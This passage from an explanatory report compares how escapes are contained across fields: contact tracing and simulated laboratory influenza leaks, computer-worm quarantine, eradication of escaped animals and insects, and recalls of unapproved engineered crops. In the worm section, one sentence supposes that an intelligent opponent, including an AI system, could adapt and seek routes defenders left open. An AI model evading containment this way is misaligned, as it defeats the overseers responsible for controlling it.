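Klinkenberg, Fraser and Heesterbeek (2006) calculate in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* that, for most diseases, tracers must find at least 1 − 1/R of infected contacts to stop the spread, where R is the reproduction number that remains after isolation. In the second example above, R was 1.5 after isolation, so tracers would have to find more than a third of infected contacts. That share is enough only if tracers reach the contacts before they become infectious. If tracers reach them later, they must find a larger share, and after a long enough delay even finding every contact will not stop the spread.

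The time available for tracing contacts differs widely between diseases. Smallpox has a long incubation period, and in the model tracers could take more than a week over each round of contacts without needing to find a larger share of them. For influenza, tracing barely worked even with no delay, and a delay of about half a day made it useless. Foot-and-mouth disease was in between, and the results changed sharply if tracing took a day or two. SARS was easier than the general rule suggests, because tracers who work backwards from a new case to its source tend to find the few patients who cause most of the infections.

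Covid-19 has a larger θ than SARS, so fast testing and tracing matter more. *The role of digital tools and emerging devices in COVID-19 contact tracing*, a review, describes a Dutch model in which 40 per cent of transmission happened before symptoms and physical distancing had already reduced R to 1.2. In the model, immediate and complete tracing lowered R to 0.8. If patients waited three days or more for a test, even perfect tracing could not bring R below 1.

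Tracing adds little when θ is very small, because isolation accounts for nearly all the reduction in transmission, although tracing can make up for patients who reach hospital late. It also adds little when θ is very large, because most of the spread comes from people who never lead tracers to their contacts. For values in between, Fraser and colleagues found that tracing could reduce transmission by up to a further factor of four, provided that isolation was already more than 90 per cent effective.

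### A simulated escape from a Dutch laboratory

The formula describes an average case in a population where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. Merler and colleagues instead simulated a Dutch population, using census data to determine who lived together and who attended which school or workplace. They then simulated the escape of a new influenza strain from a laboratory in Rotterdam. Each run began with one infected worker on a staff of 50 to 150. About 30 per cent of transmission happened at home, 18 per cent at school, 19 per cent at work and the remaining third between people who met by chance. The team tried R0 values from 1.1 to 2.5 and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each set of assumptions.

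In the simulation, the authorities began to act three days after the first case was identified. They closed the laboratory, quarantined the households of its staff and traced the contacts of every known case. When they found an infected contact, they quarantined that person's household one day later. They also closed 90 per cent of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. Tracers found 60 per cent of infected family members, classmates and colleagues, but only 30 per cent of people infected by chance encounters. Nobody received drugs or a vaccine.

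Merler and colleagues counted containment as successful if the disease disappeared within five months and infected fewer than 1,000 people. The results hardly depend on these exact limits. At an R0 of 1.5, contained outbreaks never exceeded about 200 cases, while uncontained ones passed 10,000 within five months.

Many escapes would have died out without any response. Only about a quarter became outbreaks at an R0 of 1.1, but more than 80 per cent did once R0 passed 2. The full response contained the spread more than 90 per cent of the time, but only when R0 was 1.5 or lower. Containment would therefore probably work against a virus like that of the 2009 influenza pandemic, which had an R0 of about 1.2 to 1.6, but probably not against the 1918 virus, which had an R0 of 1.8 or higher.

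Below the limit of 1.5, most failures were escapes that nobody noticed. The authorities contained almost every escape they recognised in time. For the more transmissible strains, the share of escapes that went undetected rose from at most 5 per cent to as much as 15 per cent when the chance of finding a case fell from 60 to 40 per cent. An undetected escape infected about half the population.

Successful responses were usually small. The median contained escape infected three people, and tracers had to find two of them. In the worst successful run at an R0 of 1.5, they traced 58 cases and isolated about 500 people. School closures would probably have been the most disruptive part, since they affected every family within 30 kilometres even when only three people were ill.

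### How far to trust the simulation

The most doubtful assumption is that the authorities need only three days to connect a first case to the laboratory and begin containment. The Beijing infections of 2004 went unannounced for four weeks, although SARS was already well known. A laboratory worker with a new influenza strain would look like anyone else with flu. When Merler and colleagues varied the delay, they found that the authorities could wait up to 30 days at an R0 of 1.2 if tracers found more than 60 per cent of infected contacts, and up to 10 days at an R0 of 1.5 if they found more than 80 per cent. For more transmissible strains, the authorities had three to five days.

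The chance of an outbreak also depended on location. For an R0 below 1.5, an outbreak was several times as likely after an escape in Paris as in Rotterdam, and three to five times less likely in rural Wales than in London. The 90 per cent figure therefore applies to one fairly favourable city. The team also assumed a single infected worker. If several fell ill at once, someone would almost certainly notice, but there would be more chains of infection to stop.

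Leaving out drugs makes the simulation more pessimistic. *Pandemic Influenza* (Mills, Robins and colleagues, 2006) summarises two earlier studies of a natural influenza outbreak, which suggested that antiviral drugs could raise the limit for containment slightly, to an R0 of about 1.8. But health workers would have to detect the outbreak within the first 20 cases or the first one to three weeks, and then deliver drugs to the areas surrounding 90 per cent of patients within two days of symptoms appearing.

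Mills and colleagues also point out that containing one outbreak does not remove the cause of the next. If responders have a 90 per cent chance of containing each escape, the chance that they fail at least once in seven independent escapes is slightly more than half. If dangerous strains appeared once a year on average and responders could contain 80 per cent of them indefinitely, they would delay a pandemic by an average of four years. At 50 per cent, the average delay would be one year. The delay helps if people use it to make a vaccine or reduce the number of escapes.

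Testing laboratory staff before they feel ill might shorten the most dangerous delay. Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*, simulated the escape of a virus like the original Covid-19 strain, with an R0 of about 2, into a network of 1,000 people. Without routine tests, 42 per cent of single infections grew to 50 or more cases within 100 days. Weekly tests reduced this to between 20 and 30 per cent, depending on how accurate the tests were and how quickly the laboratory isolated people who tested positive, and tests on five days a week reduced it to between 12 and 19 per cent. The simulation left out false positives, which could be a serious nuisance because real infections are so rare that most positive results might well be wrong.

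### Minutes to stop a worm

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how effective a defence would have to be to contain a computer worm, whatever technology the defence used. They modelled their simulated worm on Code Red, which had infected almost 360,000 machines in 2001. Each infected machine tried ten random internet addresses per second and infected any vulnerable machine it reached.

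The simulations varied three things: the time between an infection and the blocking of its traffic, the method of blocking, and the share of the internet's networks that took part. A defence counted as fully effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, no more than 1 per cent of vulnerable machines were infected after 24 hours. The researchers chose 24 hours because they considered it the least time in which specialists could write and distribute a cure.

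One method is to block all traffic from the addresses of infected machines. Even with every network taking part, this worked only if the networks blocked each machine within 20 minutes. There are about 4.3 billion addresses, so an infected machine that tries ten a second takes about 20 minutes, on average, to hit one of the 360,000 vulnerable machines. If the networks block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, so R is below 1 and the worm dies out.

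The other method is to block any traffic that contains the worm's code. Once defenders have analysed one infection, they can use its signature to block every later copy, so the delay occurs once instead of once per machine. This method gave them two hours to respond.

Faster worms left much less time to react. Against a worm that tried 100 addresses a second, the networks had to react within about 3 minutes if they blocked addresses, or about 18 minutes if they blocked the worm's code. At 1,000 addresses a second, even blocking the code allowed only 2 minutes. People can't coordinate a response that quickly, so Moore and colleagues concluded that detection and blocking would have to be automatic.

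### Why partial blocking fails

These reaction times assume that every network takes part. When Moore and colleagues limited participation, they found that which networks joined mattered more than how many. If three quarters of customer networks blocked the worm's code after two hours, Code Red still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. If the 40 best-connected internet providers did the same, it infected less than 5 per cent, because most traffic between smaller networks passes through a few large providers.

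Blocking by the 100 best-connected providers, which carried 99.7 per cent of the routes between networks, failed to contain a faster worm. A worm that tried 100 addresses a second could still infect 18 per cent of vulnerable machines, even if those providers reacted in less than a second.

At that speed, by a rough calculation, an infected machine hits a vulnerable one about 700 times a day. To keep each machine from infecting more than one other a day, the defenders would have to block all but one in 700 of these attempts, or about 99.86 per cent. If they missed 0.3 per cent, about two would get through each day, and each newly infected machine would start making attempts of its own. Code Red was ten times slower, so defenders could miss ten times as large a share, which is why the big providers could contain it.

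The same rule applies to disease. Responders can stop an outbreak if they miss less than 1/R0 of transmission, whether because cases have no symptoms, help comes late or some people refuse to take part. For an influenza strain with an R0 of 1.5, that share is two thirds, which is why the Dutch simulation could succeed with tracers who found only 60 per cent of close contacts. At an R0 of 3, the share is one third.

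### How growth, visibility, delay and coverage interact

The influenza and worm models have little in common technically, but the same four factors decide the outcome in both: how fast the escape grows, how many cases responders can see, how long they take to act and how much of the population or network their measures reach. Strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another only up to a point. Fast tracing can make up for some unseen cases, but in the worm model even the shortest reaction time did not make up for the 0.3 per cent of routes that the large providers did not carry.

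Growth matters most because it determines how much room for error there is in the other three. Fraser and colleagues give the doubling time as roughly ln 2 × Tg / (R0 − 1), where Tg is the average time between one infection and the next, and ln 2 is about 0.69. With a Tg of three days, influenza doubles about every four days at an R0 of 1.5, but in under a day and a half at 2.5. During a three-day delay, cases multiply by about 1.6 at an R0 of 1.5 and by about 4.5 at 2.5. The simulated Code Red worm doubled about every 14 minutes.

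Kelso, Milne and Kelly (2009), in *Simulation suggests that rapid activation of social distancing can arrest epidemic development*, modelled an epidemic in an Australian town of 30,000 people. They tested how long the town could wait before introducing a combination of school closures, home isolation, reduced attendance at work and fewer social contacts, and still keep the share of people who fell ill below 10 per cent. At an R0 of 1.5, it could wait six weeks after the first case. At 2.5, it could wait two weeks, and a four-week delay let 45 per cent fall ill. At 3.5, the measures could not keep the share below 10 per cent even if they began before the first case.

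Kelso and colleagues set an easier target than Merler and colleagues, counting the response as a success if no more than 3,000 people in the town fell ill. They also assumed the measures would stay in place until the outbreak ended. At an R0 of 2.5 this would take about five months, which they considered unrealistic.

### Where the mathematics stops applying

All of these calculations need numbers that responders don't have on the first day. Fraser and colleagues thought that R0 and θ could be estimated from the first few hundred cases, but by then a fast outbreak may already be beyond control. Even after the SARS epidemic, one set of estimates of R0 for SARS ranged from just over 1 to 7. The formula is therefore more useful for ruling out measures that won't be enough. If tracers learn early that half the patients caught the disease from people without symptoms, and R0 is clearly above 2,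 isolation alone will not be enough.

R0 is an average, so it also does not reflect uneven spread like that seen with SARS. If a few patients cause most of the infections, an outbreak is more likely to die out by chance than one with the same R0 that spreads evenly, but it is also more likely to grow rapidly if one of those patients goes unnoticed.

In *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues list many other factors that the two-number approach omits. Tracing works while there are few cases but fails when there are more than the tracers can interview, so e falls when responders most need it to be high. People are also less likely to follow rules if quarantine costs them their wages or infection carries a stigma. The goal can vary too, because "under control" may mean that the disease has gone from an area, that R is below 1, or only that hospitals can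 cope. An outbreak may be controllable in one of these senses but not in the others.

The most serious difficulty is that the escaped thing can change in response to the measures against it. The formula treats R0 and θ as fixed properties of the disease, but when a virus has just entered people, selection strongly favours variants that spread better among them. Thompson and colleagues note that control measures can also affect which variants succeed. Britain needed tighter restrictions when the more transmissible Alpha variant of Covid-19 appeared. Epidemiologists may at least be able to measure a new variant and recalculate.

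A worm's author can build the change in from the start. Moore and colleagues assumed that every copy of the worm contained the same recognisable code. If each copy looked different, networks would need a new signature for every infected machine. Blocking the code would then work no better than blocking addresses, and the two hours available against Code Red would shrink to 20 minutes. Other researchers had already described worms that would hide inside normal traffic, which amounts to raising θ on purpose. An intelligent opponent, whether a person or an AI system, could go further and look for routes the defenders had left open. An estimate of R made before the response began would then be of little use for predicting how the escape would spread afterwards.

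## Deciding whether to eradicate an escaped animal or insect

Rodents and moths breed much more slowly than influenza spreads, so a government usually has months to decide what to do after they escape. Funding the eradication for long enough is harder. Trappers may kill most of a population in the first few years, but they then have to search for animals that hardly anyone sees and no longer do much damage. If they stop too soon, the survivors rebuild the population.

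### Six conditions for eradication

The usual checklist is a set of six conditions that Bomford and O'Brien published in the mid-1990s in *Eradication of Australia's Vertebrate Pests*. The first three must hold for eradication to succeed, and the last three determine whether it is a better choice than permanent control. Bomford and O'Brien insist that an eradication campaign must have a fixed end date, because without one it is in practice permanent control.

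1. Hunters remove animals faster than the survivors replace them, even when few are left.
2. No animals come in from outside.
3. The methods put every animal that could breed at risk.
4. Searchers can detect the animals at low numbers.
5. The benefits justify the cost better than permanent control would.
6. The law and the public allow the work to be finished.

If a population grows by a fraction *g* each year, hunters must remove more than *g*/(1 + *g*) of it annually to make it shrink. Feral goats in Australia increase by about 75 per cent a year after a cull, partly because the survivors have more food, so hunters must kill more than 43 per cent of them every year. For feral horses, which increase by 20 per cent, the figure is 17 per cent. Klinkenberg and colleagues' threshold for contact tracing, 1 − 1/R, is the same formula with R equal to 1 + *g*.

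Hunters can easily kill 43 per cent of a goat population while goats are everywhere, but the last ten are very hard to kill. The campaign to eradicate goats from New Zealand's Raoul Island, which covers about 2,900 hectares, took 12 years, including 1,000 days of hunting to remove the last goat. The surviving goats learned to avoid hunters and dogs, and their birth rate doubled because the recovering vegetation gave them more food.

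Re-entry can undo a campaign that meets every other condition. By the mid-1980s California had completed 27 successful insect eradications, but 15 of them were against the same species, the oriental fruit fly. The third condition fails when some animals inherit a fear of traps or a resistance to poison, because a campaign that relies on one method then leaves those animals alive. On Kapiti Island in New Zealand, conservation staff removed the last possums by combining traps, poison and trained dogs.

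Whether the benefits justify the cost depends heavily on how much weight a government gives to the future. Bomford and O'Brien use an example in which eradication costs $16 per hectare a year for ten years and brings benefits of $8 per hectare a year for ever. If the benefits start when the campaign ends, and future dollars count as much as today's, they cover the cost after another 20 years. Economists usually discount future costs and benefits at a yearly rate *r*. The cost is then worth 16(1 − *v*)/*r* today and the benefits 8*v*/*r*, where *v* is 1/(1 + *r*)¹⁰. The two are equal when *v* is two thirds, at a discount rate of about 4 per cent. At 10 per cent, the benefits are worth less than a third of the cost.

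Public opposition can stop a campaign that is technically feasible. The US Navy tried to shoot the feral goats on San Clemente Island, off California, from helicopters. An animal-welfare group sued, and the navy had to use only non-lethal methods, which did not work. Animal-rights campaigners in Italy prevented the eradication of a small population of American grey squirrels. In *Turning the Tide*, a collection of eradication studies, Veitch and Clout (2002) argue that far more squirrels will die in later control attempts than the eradication would have killed.

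Later guidance has kept most of this structure. Landcare Research, a New Zealand institute, now lists three rules that a campaign must meet and four that are desirable. Its *Start and stop rules in pest eradication* also recommends checking who has succeeded against the same pest in similar circumstances.

### What past campaigns show

The clearest figures on past eradication attempts come from weeds. In a chapter of Veitch and Clout's collection, Rejmánek and Pitcairn analysed 53 infestations of 18 weed species that California's agriculture department tried to eradicate between 1972 and 2000.

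| Area at the start (hectares) | Eradicated | Still under way | Average hours of work, eradicated | Average hours of work, under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.1 | 13 | 2 | 63 | 174 |
| 0.1 to 1 | 3 | 4 | 180 | 277 |
| 1.1 to 100 | 5 | 9 | 1,496 | 1,577 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 3 | 10 | 1,845 | 17,194 |
| Over 1,000 | 0 | 4 | – | 42,751 |

At the department's cost of about $96 an hour, an average success on the smallest sites cost about $6,000, while the department had already spent about $4 million on each of the largest sites without finishing. Even in the three successes above 100 hectares, the plants were scattered so thinly that less than a hectare of ground needed treatment each time.

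*When are eradication campaigns successful?* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) tested four common assumptions on 136 campaigns against invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Local campaigns succeeded more often than regional or national ones, but the speed of the response, knowledge of the species and whether the site was an island made no significant difference. A second analysis by the same group, with 173 campaigns, found that speed did matter. The two results are probably compatible, since delay does harm mainly by letting the infested area grow, and an analysis that already accounts for area may find little additional effect of speed.

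*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014), the largest study, covers 672 campaigns against 130 species of insects and their relatives in 91 countries. Of the 505 campaigns with a known outcome, 395 (78 per cent) succeeded. The odds of success fell by a factor of 1.3 for each tenfold increase in area. This decline is fairly gentle. If the odds were four to one at 1 square kilometre, they would still be about 1.4 to one at 10,000 square kilometres. Governments may attempt very large eradications only when they already have good tools, which would make area look less important than it is.

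Detectability mattered much more. The odds of success were about eight times as high for species that searchers could find easily, usually because there was a trap baited with the insect's own scent. Campaigns against moths and flies succeeded about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for beetles, many of which live hidden inside wood.

Tobin and colleagues also had cost data for 141 campaigns. Their fitted line put the cost of clearing 1 square kilometre at roughly $560,000 in 2005 dollars, and each tenfold increase in area multiplied the cost by about 2.6. Area explained about half of the variation in cost, and failed campaigns cost as much as successful ones of the same size.

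Eradication succeeds most often on islands, where re-entry is easiest to prevent. Spatz and colleagues reported in 2022 that 88 per cent of 1,550 attempts to remove introduced vertebrates from islands had succeeded.

All of these success rates are probably too high because, as Tobin and colleagues acknowledge, agencies are reluctant to publicise failures. *Progress toward Environmental Weed Eradication in New Zealand* (Howell 2012) avoids much of this problem by counting every programme that one government department had run. Of 111 programmes, the department had abandoned 21, and only four had cleared all known plants, each from less than a hectare. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 78 per cent for insects, because weeds are slow to eradicate when their seeds survive in the soil, and many of the other 86 programmes may yet succeed. But it suggests that the success rate can be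 much lower when unfinished and abandoned programmes are counted.

### The spongy moth in Massachusetts

Étienne Léopold Trouvelot, a French artist and amateur entomologist, brought spongy moth eggs from Europe to his house in Medford, near Boston, in the late 1860s. He had been breeding silk-producing moths in his garden and probably hoped to find a hardier kind. Some of the insects escaped in about 1869. Trouvelot reportedly told other entomologists, but nobody acted.

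The moth, known until 2022 as the gypsy moth, was well suited to eradication at that point. Females of the European form cannot fly, so the moth spreads mainly when young caterpillars drift on the wind or people carry egg masses on wood and vehicles. For about ten years few people outside Trouvelot's street noticed it. In the summer of 1889 caterpillars stripped the trees of Medford and crawled over houses and pavements in such numbers that residents swept them up and burned them. Entomologists at the state's agricultural college identified the species only then.

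In 1890 the Massachusetts legislature voted $50,000 to exterminate the moth. The state board of agriculture soon took over the campaign and employed hundreds of men in some seasons. In winter they climbed trees and painted the egg masses with creosote. In summer they tied burlap strips around the trunks and killed the caterpillars that sheltered underneath by day. They also burned infested undergrowth and felled some trees. The standard insecticide, Paris green, scorched the leaves at strengths that killed the caterpillars, so the campaign's chemists developed lead arsenate, which farmers then used for half a century.

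By 1900 the state had spent almost $1.2 million. The caterpillars no longer stripped whole towns of leaves, but the moth still occupied about 360 square miles. The legislature had approved the money one year at a time, sometimes too late for the spring work, while the managers kept asking for more. After investigating, a legislative committee criticized the campaign as wasteful. The committee doubted that extermination was possible and thought the managers had exaggerated the danger, and the legislature stopped the funding in 1900.

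The committee had reason to doubt that the campaign would ever finish. The only way to find scattered moths was to examine trees one at a time, so the campaign failed Bomford and O'Brien's fourth condition. But the committee also concluded from the lack of visible damage that the moth was not very harmful, when the campaign had prevented at least some of the damage. The legislature then ended eradication without funding anything to replace it. By 1905 the moth occupied more than 2,200 square miles, and the state had to start paying again, this time only to suppress it.

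The federal government joined in and imported European flies and wasps that prey on the moth. In 1923 officials established a barrier zone about 250 miles long, from Canada to Long Island, where they tried to destroy every new colony. The moth crossed it within two decades. After the Second World War, cheap DDT revived the hope of eradication, and in 1957 aircraft sprayed about three million acres, including suburbs and dairy farms, but failed to eradicate the moth. Residents of Long Island sued to stop the spraying and lost, but their evidence helped Rachel Carson write *Silent Spring*, her 1962 attack on the careless use of pesticides.

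Under current policy, federal and state agencies accept that the moth will stay in the areas it already occupies. Through a programme called Slow the Spread, which expanded nationally around 2000, they place scent traps in a band ahead of the advancing population. When they find an isolated colony, they usually treat it with more of the female's scent so that males can't find mates. The programme has cut the rate of spread by more than half. Eradication also works far from the main population. Tobin and colleagues' database lists 73 eradication campaigns against the spongy moth, more than against any other species, and such campaigns became much more common after chemists identified the scent in 1970.

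### The coypu in eastern England

British farmers began breeding the coypu, a large South American rodent, for its fur around 1930. Some escaped, and by the late 1950s a large population in the wetlands of East Anglia was eating crops and reeds and burrowing into the banks that protect the region from floods.

A first campaign, from 1962 to 1965, killed about 40,000 coypus but did not eradicate them. *The Eradication of Coypus from Britain* (Baker, 2013) reports that nobody could tell at the time whether the decline was caused by trapping or by the winter of 1962–63, the coldest for 200 years. Numbers recovered in the mild winters of the 1970s.

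By then the government's Coypu Research Laboratory had been studying dead coypus for years, and it eventually dissected more than 30,000. The biologists estimated each animal's age at death and, from that, when it was born. They could then reconstruct the population's size month by month by adding up the animals that must have been alive on a given date. They calculated how cold winters and the number of trappers affected the population, and used the results to simulate future campaigns of different sizes.

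A government strategy group, set up in 1977, could therefore compare options before committing any money. The laboratory also cleared a 30-kilometre stretch of river with cage traps alone, to show that eradication was technically possible. This mattered because British law did not allow poison or spring traps against coypus, as Baker and Clarke (1988) explain in *Cage trapping coypus (Myocastor coypus) on baited rafts*.

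The second campaign began in 1981 with 24 trappers, three foremen and a manager. The agriculture ministry paid half the cost, the regional water authority 40 per cent and local drainage boards the rest. Shooting UK, a field-sports publication, reports that the campaign was to end after ten years whatever the result. Field experiments improved the methods; traps on floating rafts, for example, caught 50 per cent more than traps on land.

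Catching the last coypu would put the trappers out of work, so they had a reason not to finish. The managers therefore offered them a bonus of up to three years' pay for eradicating the coypu within six years. The bonus shrank with each further year, down to nothing at the end of the campaign.

The number of adult coypus fell from about 6,000 in 1981 to almost none by the spring of 1987. When the main trapping ended, three field staff kept searching with baited rafts and cameras. In November 1989, after a report from the public, they confirmed that there was a coypu near the village of Feltwell. An old male entered a trap a few miles away that December, and Atkinson's *Precision Extinction* treats its death as the end of the campaign. The organised search stopped in March 1990.

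Panzacchi, Bertolino and colleagues (2007), in *Population control of coypu Myocastor coypus in Italy compared to eradication in UK*, put the cost of eradicating coypus from the UK at about €5 million over 11 years, with 34,822 animals removed. Italy, which never attempted national eradication, removed 220,688 coypus between 1995 and 2000, but the population kept spreading. Control cost €2.6 million in those six years, and the animals caused €11.6 million of damage, mostly to riverbanks.

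The comparison somewhat favours the British campaign. Coypus in Italy occupied nearly 13 times the area that the British trappers covered, so €5 million would not have paid for eradication there, and the British figure leaves out damage. But the two countries spent almost the same amount per year on killing coypus, and only Britain could stop spending, because it had eradicated them. Britain was also lucky that its coypu population was isolated and that several cold winters helped the trappers. Bomford and O'Brien drew on the coypu campaign when they wrote their conditions, so its success isn't an independent test of those conditions.

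### Africanized honeybees

In 1956 the Brazilian geneticist Warwick Kerr imported queen bees from southern and eastern Africa. European honeybees did poorly in tropical Brazil, and he hoped to breed a more productive bee by crossing them with the African bees. He kept the colonies near Rio Claro, in the state of São Paulo, and covered the hive entrances with screens that let workers through but held back the larger queens. In 1957 a visiting beekeeper removed the screens, and 26 colonies swarmed with their queens.

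The bees and their hybrid descendants, known as Africanized bees, spread by about 300 to 500 kilometres a year and reached Texas in 1990. In the late 1980s, workers in a control programme in southern Mexico set traps and destroyed swarms, but this slowed the bees only slightly, if at all.

Eradication was very unlikely to succeed once the bees were established. Colonies nest in hollow trees and walls, and they swarm often. Africanized bees look so much like European ones that identifying them takes careful measurement or a genetic test, and any poison that killed them would also kill European bees. Males also mate with European queens from managed hives, so the African genes can spread into colonies that never escaped. Kerr and others distributed queens from gentler stock, and Brazilian beekeepers moved their hives away from houses and wore better protective clothing. Honey production fell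 at first but recovered, and many Brazilian beekeepers came to prefer the new bees.

Africanized bees were much less dangerous than their early portrayals in the United States suggested. American newspapers called them "killer bees" long before they arrived, and in the 1978 film *The Swarm* they derail a train and destroy a nuclear power station. Their sting is no more venomous than a European bee's, but many more bees attack when something disturbs the nest, and they pursue it further. The first person known to have been killed by them in the United States was an 82-year-old Texan who tried to remove a colony from a building in July 1993.

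By a commonly repeated estimate, Africanized bees killed about 1,000 people across the Americas in the first half-century after their escape, or 20 a year, though nobody has counted the deaths systematically. For comparison, the CDC recorded 1,109 deaths from all bee, wasp and hornet stings in the United States between 2000 and 2017, about 62 a year. Many of those deaths were caused by allergic reactions to a few stings, which European bees can cause just as well. Africanized bees killed people who would otherwise have lived, especially in the early years in South America, but beekeepers and householders could avoid much of the danger without eradicating the bees.

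### The rabbit virus that Australia decided to keep

Rabbit haemorrhagic disease, which scientists first noticed in China in 1984, is caused by a calicivirus and kills most adult rabbits within a few days. Australia had tried to control its introduced rabbits for more than a century. Bomford and O'Brien judged that Australia could not eradicate them nationally, and mentioned the virus as a possible future tool that would make control much cheaper but would not remove the last rabbits.

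Government scientists began testing rabbit calicivirus in March 1995 in fenced pens on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off South Australia. Around late September the virus spread beyond the pens, and staff killed the rabbits nearby. By the end of October it had reached the mainland and killed rabbits more than 200 kilometres inland. The researchers suspected that the wind had carried infected flies across the water, a route that fences and disinfectant could not block. An estimated ten million rabbits died within about two months.

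Officials soon gave up on containment. They were unlikely to succeed, because by then they would have had to find every infected rabbit in a thinly populated region, along with any flies that carried the virus. They also had unusually little reason to try, because the government had planned to release the virus if the tests went well, and earlier experiments had found no disease in dozens of other species. After a public consultation, Australia approved the virus for biological control in September 1996 and released it at hundreds of sites.

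Rabbit numbers fell by 90 per cent or more in some dry areas, and native plants began to grow back. The effect was weaker in cool, wet regions, where many rabbits already carried a harmless related virus that partially protected them. Rabbits later evolved some resistance, and in 2017 Australian authorities released another strain. As Bomford and O'Brien expected, the virus has suppressed rabbits without eradicating them.

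The escape took away the chance to decide beforehand. Some scientists thought the tests could not rule out the virus infecting other animals, but by the time the public could comment, refusing approval would have made little practical difference. New Zealand's government refused to import the virus in July 1997, but within weeks farmers had brought it in illegally and were spreading it with home-made mixtures of infected rabbit organs. The government soon made its use legal.

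### Eradication, a barrier or suppression

A government choosing between eradication and suppression can start with a rough calculation. If suppression and the remaining damage together cost *A* each year, all future costs are worth *A*/*r* today at a discount rate of *r*. An eradication attempt with a probability *p* of success is worth funding if it costs less than *p* × *A*/*r*. With an annual cost of $1 million and a discount rate of 4 per cent, an attempt with an 80 per cent chance of success is worth up to $20 million, and one with a 10 per cent chance is worth up to $2.5 million. The calculation leaves out damage during the campaign and harm from the campaign itself, which can be large. When Britain eradicated the muskrat in the 1930s, the traps caught about seven other animals for every muskrat, including otters and thousands of water voles.

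Eradication makes most sense for a small, isolated population that searchers can find. In Italy, trappers eventually cleared an isolated population of coypus from Lake Trasimeno, but a similar effort in wetlands connected to the Po delta had no effect because new animals kept arriving.

A barrier suits a species that spreads slowly and is already too widespread to remove. It can protect a large area for much less than eradication would cost, but the spending has to continue indefinitely. At Yathong Nature Reserve in Australia, staff spent $18,000 removing foxes from about 20,000 hectares to protect a rare bird, and then about $16,000 a year on poison baits around the edge to keep new foxes out. Slow the Spread works on the same principle but aims only to delay the moth. Africanized bees moved too fast for a barrier to help much.

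Suppression is the remaining choice when a species is widespread and mobile, and it can be limited to part of the species' range. In Italy, local coypu control helped water lilies and nesting birds recover in some wetlands, although the national effort failed.

### When to stop a campaign

The strongest sign that an eradication campaign is failing is that the known infested area keeps growing as searchers learn more. Howell found that misjudging the extent of an infestation was a major problem in the programmes New Zealand abandoned. Another warning sign is a catch per day of trapping that stays level from year to year, which usually means the animals are replacing their losses. Survivors that keep turning up in places or forms no available method can reach are also a bad sign. Campaigns can recover from any of these problems if a better method appears, as scent traps did for the spongy moth,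 but a government can suppress the pest while it waits for one.

Ending an eradication campaign after an apparent success may leave survivors behind. International plant-health practice is to declare most pests eradicated after two or three generations without a find, and California's weed teams wait three years. The wait should depend on how likely each survey is to find survivors. If each survey has an even chance of finding a surviving population, five surveys will all miss it about 3 per cent of the time. The real figure may be higher, because surveys that use the same traps tend to miss the same animals.

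Low damage, by contrast, is weak evidence for or against stopping a campaign. It may mean that the pest was never very harmful or that the campaign is holding it down. A legislature cannot tell which without an estimate of how many animals are left and how fast they would multiply. The coypu laboratory could supply such an estimate, but Massachusetts had none in 1900.

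## Recalling unapproved engineered crops from fields and food

Most crops do not survive for long without farmers, so an escaped engineered crop is usually easier to eradicate than a moth or a rodent. But its grain looks like ordinary grain, and it may be in silos, ships and packets of food by the time someone tests for it. The harm is mostly commercial. GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), an audit for the US Congress, lists six releases of unapproved engineered crops into the American food and feed supply, or into crops meant for it, between 2000 and 2008. Federal agencies found no harm to human or animal health from any of them, but several cost farmers and exporters a lot of money because buyers refused the crop.

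### How engineered plants get out and how tests find them

Wind or insects can carry pollen from an engineered crop to a neighbouring field, producing seed that contains the engineered gene. Seed that falls to the ground can also sprout the next year among a different crop. In 2002 inspectors from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) found a few maize plants that had sprouted this way in a soybean field. The company ProdiGene had engineered the maize to make a protein for a pig vaccine. The soybeans went to a grain store before the company removed the maize, and USDA ordered all 500,000 bushels there destroyed.

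Grain also gets mixed after harvest because farms and dealers share trucks and silos. Sometimes staff mislabel containers, which is how the seed company Syngenta came to sell an unapproved maize called Bt10 for about four years.

One of the two main kinds of test is a paper strip that reacts to the protein the added gene makes and gives a result in minutes. The other is a DNA test, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to measure and can detect much smaller traces. For either test, the laboratory has to know what to look for, and usually only the developer can supply that information. According to GAO, outside testing led to four of the six discoveries, and a government inspection led to only one.

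No test can show that a shipment contains no engineered grain. If a fraction *p* of the grains is engineered, a random sample of *n* grains will include none of the engineered ones with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, a laboratory must sample about 3/*p* grains. That is 300 grains if one in a hundred is engineered, and 30,000 if one in ten thousand is. Real shipments are harder to check because the engineered grain tends to lie in pockets.

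In practice, zero tolerance therefore means that one method found nothing in one sample. If laboratories take larger samples or use a more sensitive test, grain that passed last year can fail this year without having changed.

### Current thresholds

The percentages that people quote most often are for labelling and apply only to approved crops.

| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
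| Approved crop, accidental traces in food | Label required above 0.9% of an ingredient | Label required above 5% of an ingredient |
| Unapproved crop in food | None allowed | No general figure; agencies decide case by case |
| Unapproved crop in animal feed | 0.1% for some crops already approved elsewhere; otherwise none | No general figure; agencies decide case by case |

The EU chose a limit of 0.1 per cent for feed because that is about the lowest level at which official laboratories reliably get the same result. In the United States, USDA announced in 2007 that it might take no action over traces of a low-risk crop that resembled one it had already cleared. The rules are stricter for crops that make their own pesticide. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must clear the pesticide for human food, and food containing any detectable amount is illegal without that clearance.

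### StarLink maize

Aventis engineered StarLink maize to make Cry9C, a protein that kills caterpillars. Cry9C shares several properties with known food allergens, so in 1998 the EPA licensed StarLink for animal feed and industrial use but not for human food. To keep StarLink out of food, farmers and dealers had to separate it from other maize from the field to the mill, but American dealers routinely mix grain from different farms.

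In September 2000 a coalition of environmental groups announced that a laboratory it hired had found StarLink DNA in taco shells. Food companies then recalled more than 300 products. USDA bought up StarLink grain at 25 cents a bushel above the market price, and Aventis agreed to reimburse the department. Farmers had planted StarLink on less than half a per cent of the country's maize land.

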